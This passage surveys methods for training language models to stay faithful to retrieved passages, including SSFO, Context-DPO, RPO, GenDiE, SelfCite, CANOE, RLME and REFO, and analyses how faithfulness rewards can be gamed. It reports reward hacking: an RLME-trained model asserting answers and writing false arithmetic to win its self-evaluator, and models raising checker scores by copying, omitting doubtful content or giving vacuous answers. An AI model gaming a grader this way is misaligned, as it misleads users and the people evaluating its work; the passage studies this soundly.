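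In one of their catastrophic cases, they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, on average over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In another, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the requests, both answers in the pair were refusals, so for those requests the model was learning to prefer one refusal to another.

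Razin and colleagues proved how this happens in a simple case, where a model trains on one example and each answer is a single token. A model scores every possible next token using an output vector, a list of numbers specific to that token. Let $W_w$ and $W_l$ be the output vectors of the preferred and rejected tokens. For any other token *z*, training changes the log-probability at a rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi(z) \propto W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$$

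plus an amount that is the same for all such tokens. The dot product is large when the vector for *z* points in the direction that leads from the rejected token to the preferred one.

Suppose each vector were a single number on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" and "Nope" at −1, and "Yes" at 1. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives 1. Multiplying this difference by the number for each answer gives 1 for "Yes" and −1 for "Nope". Training therefore pushes answers away from "Never" and past "No" to "Yes".

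Tang and colleagues argue that the same overshoot is useful in SSFO. Suppose the rejected answer is at −1 on a scale from memory to passages, and the preferred answer, which mixes the two sources, is at 1. The difference between them is 2. Multiplying that difference by a word's position gives 4 for a word taken wholly from the passages, at 2, but only 2 for a word at 1. The trained model can therefore become more faithful than the answers it learned from.

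The argument is plausible but incomplete. Tang and colleagues apply the theorem to long answers, which it does not cover, and assume that the vectors line up in this way. Real vectors also have thousands of numbers, so the push follows every consistent difference between the two kinds of answer. If answers written with passages contain more quotations, the same overshoot favours even more quotation.

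Pairs in which the model could already answer correctly without the documents are another concern, because the two answers have much the same content, as in Razin and colleagues' pairs of refusals. Razin and colleagues prevented the damage to refusals by scoring how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers were and training only on the least similar 5% of pairs. A similar filter could also remove the SSFO pairs whose two answers have the same content.

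### Testing where the probability goes

Tang and colleagues tested their account on MemoTrap, a set of instructions to finish well-known proverbs with an unexpected word. In one example, the model must complete "If you want a thing done right, do it" so that the quote ends in "right", but the memorized ending is "yourself".

After SSFO training, the requested words became more likely on average and the remembered words less likely. The correlation between the two changes was −0.58, so the requested word's likelihood tended to rise more where the remembered word's fell more. The likelihood of other words hardly changed.

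Some of this correlation is expected because probabilities sum to 1. When two words hold most of the probability, one can rise only if the other falls. The stability of the other words is better evidence, because it shows that the probability did not move to something irrelevant, as it did in the "No" and "Never" experiment. In MemoTrap, however, the model's memory conflicts with an instruction rather than a retrieved passage. The effect on the model's choices was also small, with accuracy rising only from 73.60% to 76.28%.

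### Encouraging the displacement

If displacement helps, more of it might help more. Tang and colleagues therefore multiplied the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a constant $\lambda$ greater than 1:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_{\text{with}}) - \lambda \log \rho(y_{\text{without}})]\big)$$

The model wrote the answer $y_{\text{with}}$ when it had the passages and $y_{\text{without}}$ when it did not. The ratio $\rho$ is the same as in ordinary DPO, with the passages in the input for both answers.

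In the earlier DPO example, two different cases had the same loss. With $\lambda$ at 1.5 and $\beta$ still at 0.5, the loss is 0.35 if the preferred answer doubles in probability and the rejected one halves, but 0.26 if the preferred answer halves and the rejected one falls to an eighth. The new loss is therefore lower in the case where both answers become less likely.

The idea reverses a method meant to prevent displacement. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) multiplied the same term by a factor slightly below 1, which kept the preferred answer more likely but narrowed the gap between the two answers. They strongly discourage factors above 1. When they tried 1.05 on a general preference dataset, their Llama-3-8B model soon produced unreadable text. Their analysis suggests that a factor above 1 is safe only if the answers in most pairs are so dissimilar that making one more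 likely tends to make the other less likely. In 71.4% of the pairs in their dataset, making one answer more likely tended to make the other more likely too.

Tang and colleagues used 1.5 for Llama and Mistral models and 1.3 for Qwen, without such a collapse. Their pairs may be less alike than Yang and colleagues', or training on 800 pairs may be too brief to cause a collapse. They did not calculate how alike their pairs were.

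### Results

The table shows Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after training. NQ-Swap replaces the true answer in each passage with another name, and the model must give the replacement. NQ-Open uses ordinary passages. For the three short-answer tests, an output is correct if any part of it exactly matches a reference answer. For ELI5, which needs long explanations, GPT-4 rated each answer faithful, partially faithful or unfaithful, and the score is the share rated fully faithful. FollowBench counts how many successive levels of difficulty a model can handle when following instructions.

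| Test | Before | SSFO | SSFO with λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, % correct | 73.54 | 81.23 | 82.81 |
| MemoTrap, % correct | 73.60 | 76.28 | 78.38 |
| NQ-Open, % correct | 80.15 | 84.40 | 85.69 |
| ELI5, % faithful | 59.80 | 71.40 | 72.30 |
| ELI5, ROUGE-L | 25.95 | 29.91 | 31.48 |
| FollowBench, levels | 2.54 | 2.70 | 2.50 |

Mistral-7B improved even more, from 67.76% to 86.66% on NQ-Swap and from 52.10% to 80.60% on ELI5 faithfulness. Larger models improved less. On NQ-Swap, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained 13.9 points and the 72-billion-parameter version gained 5.7. On MemoTrap, the larger model improved only slightly, from 66.99% to 67.39%.

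The benefit of $\lambda$ is less consistent. Using it lowered Mistral's NQ-Swap score to 85.48%. On WikiPassageQA, another set of long answers, it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's share of faithful answers from 79.01% to 74.07%. Tang and colleagues also tried values of $\lambda$ on some of the benchmarks in their main results, which may slightly inflate the variant's scores.

SSFO did not harm general instruction following, unlike some rival methods. Trust-Align, which trains models to cite sources and to refuse, scored 0.12 on FollowBench with the same Llama model. SSFO's gains also carried over to other languages, despite English-only training data. Accuracy rose from 78.60% to 83.10% on Spanish questions and from 78.80% to 84.90% on Chinese ones.

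Tang and colleagues trained on fractions of the pairs, from 10% upward, to see how much data the method needs. Between 400 and 500 pairs gave about 85% of the full improvement. They think this is because the training answers match the model's own style, so training has less to change. They didn't test this explanation, which they could have done by rewriting the same answers in another style.

A developer can also use the contrast between answers with and without passages as the model writes, without any training. Context-aware decoding, a method by Shi and colleagues, computes the next-token probabilities both ways and amplifies the difference. This roughly doubles the computation for each answer. In Tang and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama's NQ-Swap score by only 1.3 points and cut its NQ-Open score from 80.15% to 69.30%. Training on the contrast worked better in those tests and added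 no computation at answer time.

All these comparisons come from one team, Tang and colleagues, who labelled the October 2025 version of their paper as work in progress. The large gains on NQ-Swap and ELI5 look reliable because they appear in several models. Differences of a point or less, such as Llama's rise from 75.31% to 75.72% on WikiPassageQA, could easily be due to chance.

### Copying, length and refusals

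None of these scores distinguishes a good answer from a copied passage. A model that pasted in the whole passage would get nearly every NQ-Swap question right, because the passage contains the expected name. GPT-4 is told to judge whether the passages support the claims in an answer, so it should also judge a pasted passage to be supported.

Tang and colleagues illustrate their method with the question "What is Cultural Imperialism often referred to as?" In the passage, a country's influence is felt in social and cultural circles, "i.e. its soft power", and changes another society's worldview. Before training, the model answered "cultural hegemony or cultural dominance", which the passage does not support. After SSFO, it repeated the passage's definition almost word for word, an answer Tang and colleagues mark as faithful.

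The model's output is faithful to the passage, but it doesn't answer the question. The user asked what cultural imperialism is called, and the model copied a sentence describing what it is. The most likely answer, "soft power", appears in the middle of that sentence, with nothing to mark it as the name the user wanted. An exact-match test that expected "soft power" would still count the output as correct. The output isn't vacuous, because it conveys information from the passage, but the user has to pick out the name. The model's Spanish answer to the same question copies the Spanish passage in the same way.

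Other examples in the paper are direct answers. Asked who first sent radio waves across the Atlantic, the trained model named Marconi and gave the date. One example of copying therefore cannot show how common copying is. Measuring the share of copied sentences before and after training, as Pham and colleagues do, would show that.

The paper and its appendices also report neither refusal rates nor answer lengths. The existing scores do rule out some bad outcomes. Refusals count as wrong on the short-answer tests, so a model that had begun to decline many answerable questions would have scored lower, not higher. On ELI5, overlap with the human explanations rose along with faithfulness, so the answers probably had not become nearly empty. But no test rewards a model for declining when it should, and the team discarded every "I don't know", so the training data contains no examples of declining,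 whether warranted or not.

Razin and colleagues found that displacement was often strongest in pairs whose rejected answer was longer than the preferred one. If answers from memory tend to be longer than answers from passages, SSFO may partly teach the model to write shorter answers.

### Context-DPO: false passages, faithful answers

SSFO uses whatever difference the passages make to the model's answers. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead constructs cases in which the passages are sure to conflict with the model's memory.

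The training examples start from facts about well-known people and places in Wikidata, a public database. For each fact, GPT-4 writes a short passage that contains it, and a program then replaces the key name with another of the same type. Some questions require up to four linked facts. In one example, the altered passages describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as an American and Željko Komšić as the US head of state. The question is who leads the country of which Moore is a citizen. The preferred answer uses the altered passages to reach Komšić, while the rejected answer uses the true facts to reach Charles III. Both answers come from fixed sentence templates, so they differ in their facts but hardly at all in style.

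On questions that need one fact, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the passage's answer 35.8% of the time before training and 69.7% after. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone raised this to only 36.9%, which is good evidence that most of the improvement comes from the contrast between answers rather than from exposure to faithful ones. The training pairs come from the same collection as these test questions, but the model also improved on altered passages from Natural Questions, from 60.7% to 98.4%.

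The main test may exaggerate the original problem because it counts an answer as faithful only if it gives the false name without disputing it or adding the true one. A model that reported the passage's claim and then warned that it was wrong would fail. GPT-4o gave an acceptable answer only 12.1% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Some of GPT-4o's failures may be sensible objections to obvious errors.

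Bi and colleagues checked whether learning to follow false passages made models less truthful when they answered without any. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed for most models. The largest drop on its main measure was two points, for Mistral-7B. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the method widely on ordinary retrieval, where most passages are true.

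Tang and colleagues tested Context-DPO on Llama-3-8B. It scored 82.76% on NQ-Swap, level with the $\lambda$ variant of SSFO. On ELI5, it raised the share of faithful answers to 66.40%, compared with 71.40% for plain SSFO. Training on purpose-built conflicts seems to help most on tests with the same kind of conflict, while training on answers in the model's own style seems to help more with long explanations.

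### RPO: letting memory win when it is right

SSFO and Context-DPO always favor the answer that follows the passages. Yan, Liu and Ling (2025) reject this approach in *RPO* because they want correct answers, and retrievers often return bad passages. They also have the model answer each question with and without passages, but they check both answers against a reference answer and keep the question only if exactly one is correct. That answer becomes the preferred one, whether or not it was written with passages.

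Training has two stages. The model first goes through ordinary fine-tuning on the questions that produced a conflict, then answers the questions again to supply new pairs. For these pairs, Yan and colleagues add a term for the passages *D* to the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)] \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log \rho(D)\Big)$$

Here $\rho(D)$ measures how much more likely training has made the passages as a continuation of the question. Dividing by their length $|D|$ stops long passages from dominating the loss. The sign is positive when the answer from the passages was correct and negative when the answer from memory was correct. Training therefore raises the probability the model assigns to helpful passages and lowers it for misleading ones. The model never calculates this score when answering a user, so any benefit must come from the changed weights.

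Yan and colleagues also explain why plain DPO struggles to train a model to prefer a remembered answer over the one in the passages. When the passages are in the input, the remembered answer may start out far less likely, and DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model limits how far training can close the gap. SSFO avoids this difficulty because it always uses the remembered answer as the rejected one.

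Results on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure entities, fit this explanation. When every retrieved passage was wrong, Llama-2-7B answered 18.6% of questions correctly before training, 19.3% after DPO and 23.5% after RPO. With normal retrieval, the figures were 48.8%, 53.6% and 55.8%. RPO's extra term therefore helps, especially when retrieval fails, but the model still answers most questions incorrectly when every passage is wrong.

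RPO therefore sometimes rewards an unfaithful answer for being true, and the methods rank some of the same pairs differently. The table applies their rules to answers about the year the Marley museum opened, which was 1986.

| | SSFO | Context-DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage gives 1986, memory gives 1987 | Prefers 1986 | Has no such pairs | Prefers 1986 |
| Passage gives 1987, memory gives 1986 | Prefers 1987 | Prefers 1987 | Prefers 1986 |
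| Both give 1986 | Keeps the pair | Has no such pairs | Drops the pair |
| Outside supervision | None | Database facts and GPT-4 | A reference answer for each question |

SSFO's rule suits questions about the terms of a contract, where the model should follow the document even when it looks odd. RPO's rule is better for general questions answered from unreliable web pages, but the user may then be unable to find the answer in the cited source. RPO also needs datasets with known answers. Yan and colleagues trained only on Natural Questions and note that this could bias the model.

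Training a model to resist misleading passages can teach it to distrust all passages, including correct ones. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave models reasoning questions with misleading, correct, irrelevant or no added information. Llama-3.2-3B trained by DPO on misleading cases alone became slightly better at resisting them, but its accuracy collapsed when the added information was correct.

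Sun and colleagues then trained the model on each pair under all four conditions, in equal shares, always marking the correct answer as preferred. Misleading information originally turned 31.5% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones. Balanced training reduced this to 20.6%, with no loss of accuracy under the other three conditions.

SSFO has the opposite imbalance, since every pair favors the answer written with the passages, and NQ-Swap rewards a model for following the passages whether or not they are correct. To balance the pairs as Sun and colleagues do, a developer would have to know which answers are correct, but SSFO's main attraction is that it doesn't need correctness labels.

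## Can a model grade the faithfulness of its own answers?

SSFO ranks two answers by how the model produced them, regardless of their content. A model that could grade its own text could instead write several answers from the same passages, choose the best, train on that choice and repeat the process. But the knowledge that led the model to invent a detail may also lead it to grade that detail as correct.

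### GenDiE: probability as a grade

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write answers and to grade them. Their method, GenDiE, handles one sentence at a time, because a long answer can mix supported sentences with unsupported ones. The grade of a sentence *a* with *m* tokens is the average log-probability that the model gives those tokens:

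$$S(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p(a_t \mid q, P, A, a_{<t})$$

Here *q* is the question, *P* the passages and *A* the earlier sentences of the answer. A sentence scores −0.22 if each of its tokens has a probability of 0.8, and −0.69 if each has a probability of 0.5.

An ordinary model's probabilities are a poor guide to faithfulness, so the first round of training has to link the two. The questions come from ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with paragraph-long human answers. Each sentence of a human answer serves as a good example. For the bad example, the model continues the same answer from the same point without seeing the passages. Training then maximises

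$$S(a) + \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{o(a)}{o(a')}\right)$$

where *a* is the good sentence, *a′* the bad one and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The odds $o(a)$ are $p/(1-p)$, with $p = e^{S(a)}$. For the two sentences above, the odds are 4 and 1, and $\sigma(\log 4)$ is 0.8. The first term is ordinary fine-tuning. It works against the displacement that occurred in SSFO, because it rewards the model for keeping the good sentence likely.

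A sentence the model writes without the passages may still agree with them, since the model may have learned the answer in training. Li and colleagues filter out pairs where this seems to have happened by measuring how much the passages help the model predict each sentence. They calculate the average negative log-probability of the answer up to and including the sentence, and keep a pair only if the passages cut this loss by a larger proportion for the good sentence, written by a human, than for the bad one. Suppose the passages cut the good sentence's loss from 2.0 to 1.0, or by 50%. The filter keeps the pair if the bad sentence's loss falls from 1.0 to 0.9, or by 10%. It removes the pair if that loss falls from 1.0 to 0.4, or by 60%, because the passages then seem to support the bad sentence better than the good one. The filter raised AlignScore on ASQA from 68.55 to 70.46.

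In later rounds, the model supplies both sentences of each pair.

1. The model writes three possible first sentences, then three continuations of each, and so on, which produces a tree of answers.
2. A program picks the complete answer that contains the most short answers from the human reference.
3. The program pairs each sentence of that answer with the alternatives written at the same point, and keeps a pair if the model gives the chosen sentence the higher score.
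4. The model trains on the pairs and the next round begins.

GenDiE uses the model's self-grade only to choose which pairs to keep, and uses human references to choose which sentences to prefer. This makes it less self-supervised than the term "self-evolving" suggests, but it also protects against empty answers, since an answer without the expected names or dates is unlikely to be picked.

The trained model can also use its grades while answering. At each step, it writes three possible next sentences for each of three partial answers, then keeps the three of the nine results with the highest average sentence score. Each answer has at most six sentences.

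The table gives the results by round. Recall is the share of the accepted short answers that appear in the output. GenDiE did not train on ConFiQA, the collection of altered passages built for Context-DPO.

| Stage | ASQA, AlignScore | ASQA, recall | ConFiQA, AlignScore | ConFiQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.27 | 41.93 | 44.94 | 34.58 |
| Round 1 | 70.18 | 43.11 | 68.82 | 71.70 |
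| Round 2 | 73.05 | 43.55 | 71.17 | 73.24 |
| Round 3 | 73.87 | 43.61 | 72.32 | 73.72 |
| Round 3 with sentence search | 84.90 | 45.75 | 80.73 | 84.63 |

Self-grading contributed less to these gains than it appears from the table. On ConFiQA, most of the improvement came in the first round, before the model had graded anything. On ASQA, the sentence grades also contributed little to the large gain from search, since an ordinary beam search, which looks for probable sequences of words, reached an AlignScore of 82.30 with the same model. The sentence search did find more of the expected content, raising recall from 43.71 to 45.75.

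Working sentence by sentence mattered more. A variant that graded whole answers scored 64.48 on ASQA, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Asked when the first iPhone was made, this variant gave the release date and called the phone "revolutionary", which the passages did not support. GenDiE gave the release date and the details of the announcement.

GenDiE's score does not account for omitted content. A sentence that restates the question is easy to predict, so its tokens might average a probability of 0.9, against 0.7 for a sentence that gives the Marley museum's opening date. The vacuous sentence would then score higher, at −0.11 against −0.36. Recall still rose on ASQA, so this did not happen often enough to matter there. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the self-grades in round 2 with an outside support checker. That version had a slightly higher AlignScore, at 73.80, but its recall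 fell to 42.30, lower than after round 1. Differences this small could be due to chance. Neither version was trained to decline questions, because the team had dropped every training question whose passages contained none of the accepted answers.

### SelfCite: deleting the evidence

A model may assign a statement high probability because the passages support it or because the model memorized it in training. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, tell these cases apart by changing the documents and measuring how the statement's probability changes. They use the result to train models to cite the right sentences.

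Let *r* be a statement, *C* all the documents and *E* the sentences that the model cites for *r*. If the citation is necessary, deleting *E* should make *r* less likely. If it is sufficient, *r* should stay likely when only *E* remains. The reward adds the two effects:

$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{necessity}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{sufficiency}} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

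In the Marley example, suppose the statement "It opened on 11 May 1986" has a probability of 0.50 with both passages, 0.40 with passage B alone, 0.05 with passage A alone and 0.04 with neither.

| Citation | Probability with only the cited text | Probability without it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 2.08 |
| Passage A | 0.05 | 0.40 | −2.08 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.04 | 2.53 |

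The reward easily separates the right passage from the wrong one, but it is highest for citing both, even though passage A does not give the date. Chuang and colleagues ran into this problem. They sample ten citations for each statement and select the one with the highest reward, which tends to be slightly longer than the original. When they trained directly on the selected citations, the average citation grew from 83.5 tokens to 152.9. On HotpotQA, citation F1, which combines how fully the citations support the statements with how many of them are relevant, fell from 64.1 to 60.5. They fixed this by padding the shorter rejected citations with nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished them from the selected ones. F1 then rose to 71.5.

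Across five long-document tasks, the model's citation F1, as judged by GPT-4o, started at 73.8. Picking the best of the sampled citations raised it to 77.5, training on those choices raised it to 77.9, and doing both raised it to 79.1. This model had already learned to cite from data made with proprietary models. Another model, which first learned from automatically generated citations, improved from 65.7 to 71.5. Using randomly shifted citations as training examples cut F1 on HotpotQA to about 42. Chuang and colleagues think this is because random shifts do not resemble the model's natural errors, which agrees with the earlier findings on crude edits.

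SelfCite scores citations with the same model that wrote the statement, and its reward identifies the text that led the model to write that statement. A model that misreads a passage will still give it a high reward, because the passage did cause the statement. And if the model has memorized the museum's date, deleting passage B hardly changes the statement's probability, so the correct citation earns little reward. Still, GPT-4o's evaluations suggest that the text a model uses is usually the text that supports its statement.

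SelfCite cannot correct omissions, because the two answers in each training pair contain the same statements and differ only in their citations. GPT-4o rated the answers themselves almost the same after training (69.8) as before (69.6).

### CANOE: can a reader recover the answer?

*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CANOE, a method whose reward does depend on what an answer leaves out. GPT-4o turns facts from Wikidata into questions, each with a passage, and the fact's last item is the correct answer. Some of the 10,000 questions require up to four linked facts, and some come with irrelevant passages. In half of the 10,000, the passage supports an answer that is false in reality, so a model that answers from memory will be marked wrong.

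For each question, the model writes its reasoning, then a long answer in full sentences and finally a short answer of a few words. GRPO trains it on the sum of three rewards, each 0 or 1:

- The accuracy reward is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the correct one.
- The proxy reward tests the long answer. The program removes the passage, puts the long answer in its place and has the same model answer the question again. The reward is 1 if this new short answer is correct.
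- The format reward is 1 if the output has the required parts.

A reader who sees only "Bob Marley's home was converted into a museum" cannot recover the date, so this vacuous answer gets no proxy reward, and neither does a refusal. When the reward was the share of supported sentences, the vacuous answer had the same positive advantage as the full one. Under the proxy reward alone, the full answer and the true but unsupported one each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 1, while the vacuous and wrong answers each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.

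In the same example, the proxy reward doesn't penalize the unsupported remark about the anniversary, because the reader can still find the date. An answer that copied the whole passage would also pass. Si and colleagues tried adding a reward for length to discourage copying, but it made no significant difference to performance. If the reader had already memorized the date, even the vacuous answer could pass. The false passages prevent this in half the data, because the memorized answer is wrong there.

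When Si and colleagues ran ordinary GRPO on the same questions without the proxy reward, rewarding only short answers, the model's responses became far too short. Asked for the type and definition of a dance, it replied "Ballet". Asked to summarise an article, it replied "Comedy clubs". GPT-4o rated the quality of long outputs at an average of 64.3 for the untrained Llama-3-8B, 23.5 after ordinary GRPO and 79.7 after CANOE.

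CANOE also made long outputs more faithful. A support checker passed an output only if the source supported every statement in it. The share that passed rose from 58.5% to 64.9% on CLAPNQ, a set of questions with long answers, and from 64.2% to 74.4% on XSum. The headline average over eleven tasks rose from 47.7 to 70.3, but this gain is less informative because most short answers had to match the reference exactly, so a model could raise its score by learning to be brief. When an output only had to contain the right answer, the average rose from 57.4 to 73.6.

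CANOE grades each response against a known answer, so a false belief shared by writer and grader is less likely to let a wrong answer pass than under self-grading. However, the model still reads its own writing and may fill in gaps that would stop a person. Declining to answer is also never rewarded, since every training passage contains an answer. One test question was what Greeks say when they break plates. Qwen2.5-7B without CANOE training replied that the passages did not mention it. The CANOE-trained version cited a sitcom character who shouts "Opa!" and suggested that Greeks might say the same. Si and colleagues mark the first reply as wrong and the second as right, although the second relies on a sitcom as evidence.

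### RLME: asking the model outright

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (RLME), Rentschler and Roberts (2026) give an evaluator model an answer and a yes-or-no question about it. The reward is the log-probability that the evaluator assigns to "yes", so a probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11 and a probability of 0.3 gives −1.20. The evaluator is often the same model that is being trained.

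The first test used school mathematics, where the results could be checked. With only the question "Is the answer correct?", Qwen3-4B-Base improved from about 30% to over 90%, roughly matching a model rewarded with the true answers.

When training continued for much longer, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to assert its conclusions, with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs $18 for free delivery. The model gave the answer as 12 before doing any sums, then wrote false arithmetic to reach it. Averaging the verdicts of four different models did not prevent the collapse, so the other evaluators must have had similar weaknesses. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the problems largely prevented it.

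To improve faithfulness, Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on 1,600 reading questions and asked the evaluator whether the passage supported the answer and whether the solution used only the passage. They added rewards based on these judgments to an ordinary reward for matching the correct answer. The added rewards raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval, whose passages contradict common knowledge, but lowered average accuracy from 62.1% to 57.0% on new questions from the training datasets. More than half of that decline came from DROP, whose questions often require counting or arithmetic. The instruction to use only supplied information may have discouraged such calculations.

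Rentschler and Roberts's experiment doesn't show that faithfulness can improve without labels, although they present the FaithEval gain as evidence that it can. The ordinary reward used labels, a third question to the evaluator revealed the correct answer, and they did not train on the two faithfulness questions alone. Those two questions don't penalize omissions, since a vacuous answer deserves "yes" to both. The grading prompt in *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) also explicitly counts sentences without substantive information as faithful.

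### Errors that writer and judge share

Research on models as judges, mostly outside retrieval, helps explain errors in self-grading. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judges preferred text with low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. Perplexity is low when a model predicts a text well, as it usually does with its own text. GenDiE's score is the negative logarithm of perplexity, so the same bias is built into its grades. Training on pairs of contrasting sentences can correct this bias only for the kinds of error that appear in the pairs.

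Perplexity only partly explains why judges favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs with similarly low perplexity, using a ratio that exceeds 1 when judges show this bias. The ratio was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. For programs that a judge recognised as its own, it was 1.88.

A model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore measures bias as the gap between the score a model gives its own answer and a trusted outside judgment of the same answer. Neither Li and colleagues nor Rentschler and Roberts made that comparison for their faithfulness grades.

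A judge model's knowledge of the world can also distort its faithfulness grades. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had nine models write text from sets of facts, some true and some altered. One judge scored the texts based on altered facts 0.049 points lower for faithfulness than those based on true facts, and another scored the same texts 0.177 points lower. Compared with human labels, the judges were slightly more lenient when the facts were true. The second judge scored 80.9% of texts within one point of the human score, so its overall agreement did not reveal the bias. A model that grades its own answers uses the same knowledge to write and to judge, and may well approve the remark about the anniversary of Marley's death because the remark is true and matches that knowledge.

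### REFO: self-made answers, outside judge

One remedy is to let the model write the training answers but have a different model grade them. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *REFO*, did this in a method that extends SSFO over several rounds. Each of up to five rounds uses 1,000 new questions from MS MARCO and has two steps:

1. The model builds preference pairs as in SSFO and trains on them with DPO.
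2. The updated model and its previous version both answer with the passages. The updated model's answer becomes the preferred one, and the model trains again. This step can run twice.

Newer answers are not always better, so a separate model, HHEM-2.1-Open, scores how well the retrieved documents support each answer in a pair. REFO drops the pair unless the preferred answer scores higher by a minimum margin, which rises from 0.2 to 0.4 for the first step and from 0.1 to 0.3 for the second.

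Llama-3-8B reached 90.08% on NQ-Swap and 92.02% on NQ-Open after REFO, compared with 81.23% and 84.40% after SSFO. REFO used several times as much data, so the extra rounds alone may explain part of its lead. Llama and Mistral scored lower without the second step. The checker helped Llama and Qwen but not Mistral, perhaps because the margin left Mistral too few pairs.

An outside checker doesn't share what the answering model memorized in training, but it makes its own errors. If the same checker were used for both training and final scoring, those errors would count as improvements. Wang and colleagues avoid this by reporting matches with reference answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) trains its reward model on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and uses Claude 4.5 Sonnet to grade the results. This is a weaker precaution, because two models from one developer may well make some of the same mistakes.

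As with SSFO, the short-answer scores make widespread over-refusal unlikely but cannot rule out copying. The paper's example of a preferred answer, about moving pictures to a memory card, follows its passage almost word for word. HHEM measures only whether the passage supports the answer. If the newer answer gives no information and the older one gives the date along with an unsupported remark, the difference in their scores can exceed the margin, and DPO will then train the model to leave out the date.

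## Why can training for faithfulness produce evasive answers?

A support checker scores only the sentences an answer contains, so leaving out something the reader wanted does not lower the score. A model trained on that score can learn to be more careful, but it can also drop doubtful sentences, copy from the passages, write sentences no one could dispute, or decline to answer. Experiments have produced all four shortcuts, but nearly all of those experiments used a checker's score as the training signal. There is much less evidence about methods such as SSFO, which train on pairs of the model's own answers without a checker.

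### Leaving out doubtful sentences

Suppose an answer has ten sentences. The passages support each of seven sentences with probability 0.95 and each of the other three with probability 0.70. If the reward is the share of supported sentences, its expected value is

$$\frac{7 \times 0.95 + 3 \times 0.70}{10} = 0.875$$

Removing the three doubtful sentences raises the expected reward to 0.95 but lowers the expected number of supported sentences from 8.75 to 6.65. The table adds three other versions of the answer, assuming that the checker always accepts a vacuous sentence.

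| Version | Expected reward | Supported, informative sentences | Unsupported sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten sentences | 0.875 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| The seven safer ones | 0.95 | 6.65 | 0.35 |
| The seven safer ones and three vacuous ones | 0.965 | 6.65 | 0.35 |
| One of the safer ones | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| One vacuous sentence | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The most informative version has the lowest reward, and the version that tells the reader nothing has the highest.

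Removing a sentence raises the expected share of supported sentences whenever that sentence is less likely to be supported than the others are on average. Even a sentence with a 0.94 chance of support lowers the expected reward if the rest of the answer averages 0.95. Unless all the remaining sentences are equally likely to be supported, cutting the least likely one raises the expected reward.

Some of these cuts help the reader. On average, 2.10 of the three doubtful sentences are supported and 0.90 are unsupported, so removing them helps if an unsupported sentence does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a supported one does good. That is plausible for an answer about a drug dose but less so for one about a museum's history. The reward does not depend on this ratio, so it favours the same cut in both cases.

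The incentive is stronger when the whole answer gets a single verdict. If the sentences are independent, the chance that the passages support every sentence is about 0.24 for the full ten-sentence answer, 0.70 for an answer with only the seven safer sentences, and 0.95 for an answer with only one of those seven.

### Why copying raises the reward

Pham and colleagues derive a simple equation for the effect of copying. An answer has *n* sentences, of which $n_c$ are copied and $n_a$ are authored. The checker supports a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and a share $s_a$ of the authored ones. The reward is then

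$$R = \frac{n_c s_c + n_a s_a}{n} = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

where $\rho$ is now the share of sentences that are copied, $n_c/n$, and not the probability ratio in the DPO formulas. If the checker supports copied sentences more often than authored ones, the reward rises in a straight line with the share of copying.

For the untrained Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, the checker rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. That makes $s_a$ 0.847 and $s_c$ 0.958, so the reward is $0.847 + 0.111\rho$. Increasing the share of copied sentences from one fifth to four fifths would raise the reward from 0.869 to 0.936, even if the model's own sentences became no more reliable. The incentive to copy is almost twice as strong on ELI5, where the checker rejected 23.9% of authored sentences and 3.0% of copied ones.

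The equation holds for any answer, but using it to make predictions assumes that the two support rates stay the same when the model copies more. The untrained models' answers suggest that this is roughly right. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from four models. Among answers to the same question, those with more copying scored higher, for every model and every set of questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer of the eight raised the share of copying even before any training.

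A model can benefit from staying close to the passages' wording without copying it exactly. When the team sorted the sentences the model wrote itself by their similarity to the nearest passage sentence, the checker marked 74.8% of the least similar third as supported, compared with 91.4% of the most similar third.

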